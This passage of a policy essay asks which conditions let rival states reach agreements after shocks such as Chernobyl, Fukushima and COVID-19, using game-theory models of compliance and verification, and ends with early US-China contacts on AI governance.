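| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Regular assessments, and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" |

The main difficulty was how to treat existing plants. European regulators had required owners to keep upgrading old reactors, and Hibbs explains that owners could afford it because they sold electricity in tightly regulated markets. American owners faced more competition, and their regulator had preferred cheaper measures. Opponents of the amendment said that modernising some old reactors would be so expensive or difficult that the reactors would have to close. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their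 governments, because their designs met safety targets in different ways and a badly worded rule could favour a competitor.

A senior American official quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* gave a different reason, saying that ratifying an amendment would have distracted the parties from getting every country to take part. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought that some governments opposed the amendment because they could hardly have got it ratified at home, and that many feared the cost of refitting old plants. Wanner's explanation seems more convincing, because nearly every country with nuclear power plants already belonged to the convention.

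Wanner told the press that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. But in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement published by his own agency, ENSI, he called the declaration a success. The declaration obliged governments, at least politically, to report on improvements to old plants, but they did not have to make any they considered impractical.

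Timing may have mattered too. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, whereas Switzerland submitted its amendment 33 months after Fukushima. But an earlier proposal would probably also have failed, because the United States, China and India had rejected compulsory standards soon after the accident.

### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 killed around seven million people and brought the world economy almost to a standstill, according to UN Geneva (2025). In December 2021 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. They approved the text in committee on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Italy, according to IISD. The members adopted the text by consensus on 20 May.

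The United States took no part in the vote, although it had played a central role in the negotiations (Euronews, 2026). On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order withdrawing the country from the WHO and ending American participation in the treaty talks (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal took effect a year later. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites the WHO's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China", its failure to reform and its lack of political independence.

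*The Trump presidency*, an article on global health, argues that the American departure made it easier to agree on sharing technology and medical products, which the United States had resisted. That may be true, but the departure also means the agreement will not bind the United States even if it comes into force.

The agreement requires little of the countries that stayed. It explicitly denies the WHO any authority to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Negotiators also removed the word "compliance", as Deol, Hannon and colleagues (2025) report in *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, and for now governments need only submit periodic reports.

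Even this agreement is not yet in force. The negotiators postponed the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous viruses and what they would get in return, to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under it, a country that finds a new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. Participating drug companies would make vaccines, tests and medicines available to the WHO, with a target of 20 percent of their production during a pandemic. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is adopted. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and, as of December 2026, has none.

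Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. That month they gave themselves another year, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes two rival plans. African countries want each country or region to keep control of its samples and raw data, and want companies to sign binding contracts before they get access. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several kinds of access. It worries that strict obligations from the first stage of research would slow the work and drive companies to get their data elsewhere.

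Many poorer countries have only the virus itself to bargain with, and they lose that leverage once its genetic sequence is public. They also remember that rich countries bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries at the November talks, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

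The November session was the ninth since July 2025 and ended without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments repeated their promise to finish by May 2027. The WHO's tobacco treaty came into force about two years after its adoption. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in 2029, nine years after the pandemic began.

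Members made faster progress with existing rules. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The amendments came into force in September 2025, but Trump's order rejected them too.

### Neither severity nor cross-border harm is enough

COVID-19 is the clearest evidence that even a terrible event may not force rivals to agree. It killed far more people than all the other shocks discussed here combined, yet almost seven years after it began, no new treaty is in force and the United States has left the World Health Organization, which would run one. Fukushima had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl but led to a weaker result. Severe harm is not necessary for agreement either, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol when the ozone hole had no known victims.

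Harm that crosses borders is not enough to bring a strong agreement either, since COVID-19 reached almost every country. The 1983 and 2001 incidents also involved both rivals directly. Flight 007 carried passengers from more than a dozen countries, and their deaths led to a rule about airliners but did nothing to revive the arms talks. Cross-border harm may still help, since Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe and led to two treaties within months, while Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to none.

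## Which conditions separate the cases

Some condition other than the scale of the harm must determine whether rivals reach an agreement after a shock. Most political science theories about how shocks change policy explain what a single government does, but an agreement between rivals requires at least two governments to change course at about the same time.

### Policy windows and focusing events

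The American political scientist John Kingdon published the idea of a policy window in 1984, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Specialists kept working on their favourite proposals for years, whether or not anyone was interested, and waited for a problem that would make the proposals look useful. They did not usually start with a problem and look for a solution. Kingdon called people who push proposals in this way policy entrepreneurs. Jess Gorkin, the magazine editor who campaigned for a link between Moscow and Washington before the missile crisis, was one.

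A crisis leads rivals to cooperate only if both governments are open to it at the same time. Early in 1984 only Washington was, and by the time Gorbachev took over in Moscow, the alarms of autumn 1983 had lost their urgency.

Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events*, which can create openings for policy change. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as the government, so officials cannot quietly ignore them. The Cuban crisis was a focusing event, but Able Archer was not, because the public did not notice it. *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some disasters change policy. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Congress had been arguing about a single law on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. It passed the law in 1990, after the tanker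 *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989.

The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* adds that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. That is surely right, but it means the theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones.

### What leaders learn, and from whom

A shock can also change what leaders believe. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found that the degree of learning varied across five areas of the nuclear relationship: the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race and the structure of each side's forces. He distinguished simple learning, in which a government finds a better way to reach the same goal, from complex learning, in which it changes the goal.

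The hotline was an example of simple learning, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had learned that a crisis could escape their control but still wanted to prevail in the Cold War. Frightened rivals can therefore reach an agreement without becoming friendlier.

It is difficult to prove that a leader has learned anything, because new circumstances can produce the same change of policy. *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis (Weil, 2011), compares theories of learning with other explanations of Khrushchev's conduct, including the nuclear balance, domestic politics and relations with China. The quarrel with China is the strongest alternative to learning as an explanation for the test ban.

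Leaders who do not understand a danger have to rely on experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, used the term *epistemic community* for a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. When officials are uncertain, they ask these experts for advice, and the experts' interpretation of the problem affects what governments think their interests are. If the experts also gain posts in ministries and international organisations, their influence can outlast the original alarm.

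The ozone treaty fits this account well because its expert panels kept showing governments that they could go further. In the same special issue, Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) credited American experts with a key role in the idea of nuclear arms control, though those experts were several factions united mainly by common opponents.

But experts can agree long before governments do. Scientists from both blocs worked out in 1958 how to detect nuclear tests, but the treaty took another five years. Haas accepted that experts' influence depends heavily on how power is distributed between states. One study in the special issue, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research had focused narrowly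 on scientists, often in a single case. Such research cannot show how often governments ignore experts who agree with one another.

### Do shocks end rivalries?

Statistical studies of rivalry cover many more cases but were designed to answer a different question. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries between states since 1816. They classed 63 of these (about 5 percent), including the American-Soviet rivalry, as enduring, which roughly means at least six military confrontations over twenty years or more.

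In 1995 Goertz and Diehl compared the dates when enduring rivalries began and ended with the dates of large political shocks. They counted world wars, civil wars, transfers of territory, shifts in the balance of power and the independence of new states as shocks. They found that shocks were "a modest necessary condition" for both the start and the end of a rivalry. Rivalries tended not to end without a shock, but a shock did not guarantee an end.

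*Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) tested this explanation against others on 63 enduring rivalries. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an ongoing rivalry will end in the coming year. That chance could vary with the rivalry's age and with changing conditions, such as a new regime or a shock. The effect of age is proportional to tᵖ⁻¹, where t is the age in years and p is estimated from the data. If p is 1, age makes no difference. If p is 2, a rivalry in its fortieth year is twice as likely to end in the coming year as one in its twentieth.

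The study found that the chance of an ending rose with age. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes, while the results for shocks depended on how the shocks were measured.

These findings are weak support for the power of shocks, even though most of the shocks studied were far larger than a reactor accident. The American-Soviet rivalry outlasted the Cuban crisis by almost thirty years. The findings also suggest caution about crediting shocks for treaties, because if an outcome becomes more likely every year anyway, a shock that happens just before it will get too much of the credit.

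### Scoring the cases

Seven conditions recur in these theories and in the case histories. The table below scores each case on all seven, and "partly" means the condition held only to a limited degree. Where no strong agreement followed, the scores refer to the main step available to governments: binding emergency rules after Three Mile Island, missile limits in 1983, dependable military contacts between the United States and China, compulsory reactor standards after Fukushima, and the Pandemic Agreement.

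| Case | Both sides feel endangered | Cause is clear | Proposal is ready | Trusted forum or channel | Can check without exposing secrets | First step is cheap | Leaders can sell it at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement followed** | | | | | | | |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early notification, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
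| Montreal, 1987 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| London and Copenhagen, 1990–92 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Little or no agreement** | | | | | | | |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| War scare, 1983 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| EP-3 and balloon, 2001 and 2023 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
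| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

**Both sides feel endangered.** This condition nearly separates the two groups. Miller writes that the missile crisis "chastened leaders on both sides". Chernobyl contaminated the Soviet Union and Western Europe and worried every government that ran reactors. The ozone hole had no known victims in 1987, but by 1990 scientists had measured ozone losses over the countries that were negotiating. In every failure except COVID-19, the danger seemed to be one country's problem, or each side mostly saw a threat from the other.

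**A clear cause** does not separate the cases that led to cooperation from those that did not. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Governments knew what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but neither accident led to comparable cooperation.

**A proposal and a forum exist.** All the successful cases had both, but so did Fukushima. A proposal and a forum seem to help mainly by speeding up agreement, as with the Chernobyl conventions and the amended health regulations after COVID-19.

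**Governments can check compliance without exposing secrets.** Every success met this condition too, and the test ban became possible only after negotiators gave up on banning underground explosions. But easy checking does not give governments a reason to cooperate. Chinese officers did not answer calls from the United States, even though it would know immediately whether they had.

**The first step is cheap.** The 1963 and 1986 agreements cost very little. The ozone cuts cost more, but substitutes were getting cheaper and a fund helped poorer countries. Proposals to close old reactors or share vaccines, which would have been expensive, failed or stalled. A low cost was not enough after Three Mile Island, when governments had a cheap step available and did not take it.

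**Leaders can sell it at home.** As scored, this condition separates the groups perfectly, but the scoring is nearly circular, because the main evidence that a leader could sell an agreement is that the leader did. Evidence from before the outcome is stronger, such as Kennedy's need to win over the Joint Chiefs before the Senate voted.

Leaving that last condition aside, two of the conditions together separate the successes from the failures, though no single one does. In every success, both sides felt at least some danger and the first step required at most a modest sacrifice. Every failure lacked one or the other entirely.

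### How little ten cases can prove

Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, so ten cases leave most combinations untested. Some patterns could easily be due to chance. If four out of five shocks happen in a field that already has an international forum, and forums have no effect on success, five successes picked at random would all have a forum about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

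The five cases are not all independent, because the hotline and the test ban followed the same crisis and two rows of the table concern the same ozone treaty. With three independent cases, the chance rises to about half.

The pair of conditions that fits all ten cases is also fragile. It emerged only after the scoring, and anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended. Changing one score can break the fit. The United States received little fallout from Chernobyl, so a strict scorer might say that the accident did not endanger both superpowers. The Early Notification Convention would then be a success that did not meet the first condition.

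Comparisons over a short period are better evidence, because fewer other things change during it. The hotline was cheap and easy to check, and it was already under discussion in April 1962, but the two governments agreed on it only after the missile crisis. The IAEA's members likewise moved from voluntary advice in 1985 to a binding convention in 1986. Gorbachev had come to power in between, but Chernobyl is the obvious explanation.

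The contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl suggests the same thing, although by 1986 the agency also had its guidelines. These comparisons support the idea that a danger felt by both sides can lead rivals to conclude an agreement they were already close to making. They provide less evidence on whether fear can make rivals accept an agreement that requires large sacrifices.

### Two published lists

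Two recent publications give similar lists with AI in mind. An essay on The Option Space examined Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 and named five conditions. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, used desk research and expert interviews to study the financial crash of 2007–08, COVID-19 and WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017.

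The Chatham House paper gives several overlapping lists, which the last column combines.

| Condition | The Option Space | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides feel endangered | Harm crosses borders | Harm affects all major powers equally |
| Cause is clear | Clear attribution | Clear facts and framing |
| Proposal is ready | Available solutions | Recommended, but not listed |
| Trusted forum or channel | Existing institutions | Existing institutions, trusted experts |
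| Can check without exposing secrets | Not listed | Not listed |
| First step is cheap | Not listed separately | Not listed |
| Leaders can sell it at home | Political alignment | Aligned incentives, concentrated authority |

Both lists of conditions include a clear cause, which the Montreal Protocol did not have. Both publications also treat the disputed origin of COVID-19 as a reason for the poor response. The dispute certainly badly damaged relations between the United States and China, but it does not explain why the Pandemic Agreement has stalled. African and European governments would still disagree about who controls virus samples if everyone knew where the virus had come from.

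Requiring that rivals suffer equal harm looks too strict. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union far more than anyone else, and two conventions followed. COVID-19 hit every major power and led to much less cooperation. The Option Space requires harm that crosses borders, but that does not cover the missile crisis, in which the disaster never happened. The leaders in 1962 shared a fear of what might come next.

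Both publications emphasize the importance of existing institutions. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that WannaCry led to little international governance "precisely because no institution had jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms". This explanation is incomplete, because a United Nations group of government experts was already discussing rules for cyberspace. The group broke up without a consensus in June 2017, a month after the attack. It had no power to run an emergency response, but it gave governments that wanted new rules a place to negotiate them.

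Their advice to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties has better support. Besides the cases in the table, they point to an American-led draft on HFCs that was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. No sudden shock preceded that agreement, so a good draft can be useful even without a shock.

The financial crash is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the importance of a cheap first step. Governments responded with the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital at considerable cost. Governments may accept an expensive step when the danger is as large and immediate as the crash. But other conditions may also have helped. Banking regulators from the leading economies had been meeting in Basel since the 1970s, each country enforces the rules on its own banks, and nobody feared that a rival's army would gain from them.

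The largest omission from both lists is checking compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss it elsewhere as an obstacle, writing that China cannot accept outside access to the confidential inner workings of its AI models, much as Khrushchev refused inspectors in 1963.

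## Why agreements born of crises tend to be narrow and cheap

The agreements that rivals reached soon after a crisis required little of them, and even the first ozone treaty required cutting CFCs only by half. Governments have mostly complied, perhaps because they had committed to so little.

### Easy promises are easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states keep most of their treaties even though few treaties carry penalties. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration and changed circumstances, and recommended help and negotiation instead of punishment.

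Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. The orchestras in her district have lost three quarters of their rehearsals but make no more mistakes than those in the next district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

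A treaty's depth is how much it requires states to do beyond what they would have done without it, so measuring depth means estimating what they would have done. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, is on course for 120, and signs a treaty that limits it to 90. The treaty requires a cut of 10 tonnes from the present level and 30 from the trend. But if a cheap substitute would have brought emissions down to 85 tonnes anyway, the treaty requires no additional cut.

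In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) describes how he and two colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements on depth (how much behaviour changed after the agreement) and on the strength of their penalties. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, while ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger penalties, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Downs calls the depth scores crude, and they may credit agreements with changes that were coming anyway.

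He also groups notification of nuclear accidents with rules for bank transfers, where nobody gains by breaking an agreed procedure. That seems wrong, because Soviet officials in 1986 thought they had a good deal to gain from silence. A government gives up little when it signs a duty to notify, but it may have a lot to lose by complying after an accident.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Ambitious promises are also harder to keep. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both states have reason to race. If the same rivals face the choice every year, a state that cheats gains now, but the other may stop holding back from then on.

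Each state gets T if it cheats while its rival holds back, R if both hold back, P if both race, and S if it is the one cheated. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats and then races for good. Lasting restraint is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Cheating brings T once and P every year after that, or T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if

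w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Some invented numbers illustrate what a shock can do. S is −5 throughout, which is why neither side wants to hold back alone, though it does not enter the formula. In a shallow deal, T is 5 and R is 3. In a deep deal, R rises to 5 because mutual restraint is worth more, but T rises to 12 because the rival being cheated has given up so much. The table gives the lowest w at which each deal holds.

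| Stage | P (both race) | Shallow deal | Deep deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Just after it | −3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Fear fading | −1 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Fear gone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

If both governments have a w of 0.55, the shock makes the deep deal possible, but once P rises above about −0.7, each side does better by cheating. The shallow deal survives even after P returns to 1, so governments that expect their fear to fade have good reason to choose it from the start.

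Rivals can sustain a deep deal for longer if they use the time to change the other payoffs. If the deal includes a trade penalty that lowers T from 12 to 8, the threshold once P returns to 1 is 3/7 (0.43), which is lower than for the shallow deal. The ozone treaty's trade limits and cheaper substitutes both reduced what a country could gain by cheating.

Downs and colleagues reach a similar result with a model of tariffs. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value each period at 0.95 times the one before it. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

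### Holding out for better terms

With a w of 0.55, the two governments could also have kept the shallow deal before the shock. Fear of cheating therefore cannot be the only reason rivals leave cheap proposals unused for years, as Washington and Moscow did with the hotline. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that each has reason to hold out for better terms.

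In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and waiting is costly. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay in years is

d / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)],

where d is how much more a state gets from its preferred deal than from the other one, r is the yearly rate at which both discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal.

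If d is 1, r is 10 percent and each side loses 1 a year without a deal, the expected delay is five years. If a shock raises that loss to 5 a year, the delay falls to one year. If the states also narrow the deal until d is 0.2, it falls to just over two months. The shock shortens the delay by making rivals more impatient for some agreement, and narrowing the deal shortens it further by giving them less to argue about.

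Governments that care more about the future are more likely to keep a deal, but they also hold out longer for a good one because they expect to live with the terms for years. McDonnell found that nuclear cooperation between great powers was more likely when policymakers had long time horizons, which supports only the first effect. The political scientist Tingley argues that valuing the future highly also gives a state more reason to go to war now if it expects to lose bargaining strength.

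Fearon uses the early Cold War to question whether fear of cheating kept agreements shallow. If it had, leaders should have regretted missing deep agreements and looked hard for better ways to verify them. But in 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the Soviets to give in first. He wrote that their economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return.

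Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* likewise puts willingness to make a deal before the technical problems of enforcing one. But verification was a real obstacle to the test ban, as Fearon himself accepts.

### Inspectors see too much

The thresholds in the table assume that each side notices cheating within a year. If detection takes two years, the cheating side collects T twice. The thresholds before the shock then rise from 0.50 to 0.71 for the shallow deal and from 0.64 to 0.80 for the deep one.

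Inspectors could shorten the delay. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that states so often refuse to admit them because inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side to attack or to win an arms race. If no level of access satisfies both governments, they do not reach a deal.

A simplified version of their model shows why this narrows agreements. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state that might cheat. A secret attempt to arm costs it 4 and has a 20 percent chance of success in any period, and success would be worth 60. The expected gain from trying is 0.2 × 60 − 4 = 8, so the chance of losing the deal must be at least 80 percent to deter it. The other side will learn of any successful attempt, so inspectors must catch three quarters of the failed ones (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8). If success were worth only 40, they would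 need to catch only a quarter.

Suppose any access good enough to catch more than half of these attempts would also expose the state's defences. The state can then accept limits on the less valuable weapon but not on the more valuable one.

Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in disputes that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They did not limit aircraft or armies, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude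 that without this problem the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. That is hard to know, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam regardless of what inspectors found.

Careful design can ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, but later decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited access. American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles.

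Better satellites can make inspections unnecessary, as they did for the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Outside inspectors can also help if both sides trust them to report cheating and keep everything else secret.

### What a short window leaves out

The diplomats who wrote these agreements also had little time. If governments find it easier to go without a deal as fear fades, each month of drafting makes the other side more willing to wait. Negotiators therefore start from an existing text, usually one from which governments have already removed the most objectionable parts. Even when an ambitious draft is available, they may choose the modest one. The United States and Britain presented drafts of both a full and a partial test ban in August 1962, and the partial one became the treaty.

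The need for ratification also tends to keep agreements narrow and cheap. A president who needs two thirds of the Senate has to win over senators who worry little about the danger and a lot about the rival, and the vote may come after the public has lost interest. The hotline agreement did not need a Senate vote. The faster ozone cuts of 1992 were expensive, but governments adopted them as an adjustment, which was binding without ratification. This is some evidence that the depth of an agreement depends on legal procedure as well as on the cost of the measure.

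Governments also leave out whatever they value most for their own defence. They exempted underground tests in 1963 and nuclear weapons accidents in 1986, and in 1987 they froze rather than cut the halons that their armed forces wanted. These exemptions let governments keep something valuable, often without having to let a rival inspect it. Narrowing an agreement can therefore remove several objections at once, which makes it tempting when time is short.

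### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested the depth of the first Montreal Protocol by asking whether countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s went beyond what each would have made for its own benefit. A protected ozone layer is a public good because every country benefits from it, including those that did nothing to protect it. Even without cooperation, countries provide some of a public good, and richer ones usually provide more.

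Sandler and Murdoch found that countries' cuts in ozone-depleting emissions fitted the view that governments wrote into the Montreal Protocol what they were already willing to do. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, an earlier version of their work, reported that national income and two measures of how much a country valued ozone protection explained most of the differences between countries' cuts.

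Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected to the data. Most of the emission figures were estimates, and they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. He suspected that the estimation method had helped produce the close relationship between cuts and income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the data were the right ones to use because policymakers had relied on them at the time. But if the estimation method created the pattern, it would be in the data no matter who had used them.

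Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing expected emissions with and without cooperation. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified the protocol and rejected free riding (leaving the effort to others) as a motive. Ratification is a separate question from the protocol's effect on emissions, because a country can ratify a treaty that requires nothing new of it.

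The evidence does not settle how deep the 1987 treaty was. Downs and colleagues treat cuts made before a treaty takes effect as a sign that the treaty changed little, but firms may have cut early because they saw the treaty coming. None of this work shows that countries would have ended CFC production by 1996 on their own, so the first round may have been shallow even if the later ones were not.

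### Peacetime agreements are mostly shallow too

If crises made agreements shallow, rivals should reach deeper ones in calmer times. The main American-Soviet missile agreements only partly support this. The table uses the assessments of Downs and colleagues, except for the 1987 treaty, where it uses Coe and Vaynman's.

| Agreement | What it required |
|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Froze land-based launchers, but let the Soviet Union finish those under construction and allowed more submarine missiles |
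| SALT II, 1979 | Reduced launchers, but left room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated all land-based medium-range missiles |
| START, 1991 | Cut launchers and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent |

The SALT negotiators had years to work and faced no immediate crisis, yet their agreements mostly allowed what each side already planned. The deep cuts came when Soviet policy was changing fundamentally, and START was signed in the Soviet Union's last months. Downs and colleagues doubt that such cuts show much about cooperation between lasting rivals, because one of the rivals was disappearing. The 1987 INF Treaty is harder to dismiss, since the Soviet Union still had its army and its alliance.

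The best peacetime example of depth is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade. Downs and colleagues call it both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most violations. For example, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Coe and Vaynman count the treaty as a success. Both views can be right, because the British Admiralty knew that spies would miss small excesses and did not think such excesses mattered much.

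The 1958 testing moratorium went even further while it lasted, since it also covered underground tests. But both governments had just finished a series of tests and could end the pause whenever they liked.

An analysis in War on the Rocks, a security policy website, concludes that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are better. Rivals seem to make mostly shallow agreements in either case. A shock has a clearer effect on when they agree than on how much they give up, although the Basel III banking rules show that a demanding agreement can follow a shock.

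### Stepping stones and substitutes

Supporters of a shallow agreement often call it a first step, and some scholars of international law recommend starting with one. They favor an agreement that is open to almost every country, requires little of members, relies on near-unanimous decisions and avoids penalties. They hope that years of discussion will persuade governments to do more.

Downs tested this idea on the same 50 environmental agreements. Fourteen had started with many members and weak enforcement. Seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and had admitted others later. The typical strict agreement achieved significantly more cooperation, even after he allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the weakly enforced agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. Strict enforcement did not deter countries from joining, since membership of the strict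 agreements grew by an average of 308 percent.

Seven agreements is a small sample, and governments did not choose their type at random. Countries that set up a strict agreement may already care more about the problem. Downs accepts that the approach will not suit every field, particularly security, where an agreement without the most difficult states may be of little use. The US hotline, for example, had to include the Soviet Union from the start.

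He also found that agreements usually gained stronger enforcement as they deepened. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed to cut trade barriers much further in the 1990s, they also made rulings binding unless every member voted to reject them.

Attempts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea followed a similar course. Downs and colleagues describe how tanker operators ignored limits on dumping oil for more than twenty years. From 1978 governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check in port. The tanks were expensive to install, but almost all tankers complied because a ship without the right certificate could lose about $20,000 a day if detained.

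These examples suggest that a shallow agreement leads to deeper ones if governments later make cheating easier to detect or less profitable. Governments did this for the ozone treaty but not for the test ban or the Early Notification Convention, and neither of those grew deeper. The hotline led to more communication channels, but each required about as little of governments as the original.

A shallow agreement can also take the place of a deeper one, if it satisfies the public or gives opponents of the deeper one something to defend. Critics of the test ban have evidence of both, although a complete ban was not available in 1963. To show that a first step blocked a second, they have to show that governments would otherwise have taken the second, which is usually harder than showing that they never took it.

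Fearon's model also suggests a drawback to presenting an agreement as the foundation for later ones. If governments expect its terms to govern them for decades, they will bargain harder over them, and the opportunity the crisis created may pass before they finish. Scheduled reviews reduce that risk because a government that dislikes the first terms can hope to change them, but only if it expects the other side to be willing to renegotiate once the fear has passed.

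## 2023 to December 2026: the United States and China agree on an AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They reached the agreement during a friendly state visit, with no open crisis between them, and their commitments were about as limited as the ones frightened rivals usually make. Their contact on AI over the previous three years had produced little except statements.

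### Statements before 2026

In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI.

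Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The US government had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over its export controls. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi did agree on one sentence, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision, so the promise required neither to give anything up. Each also had no way to check whether the other was keeping the promise.

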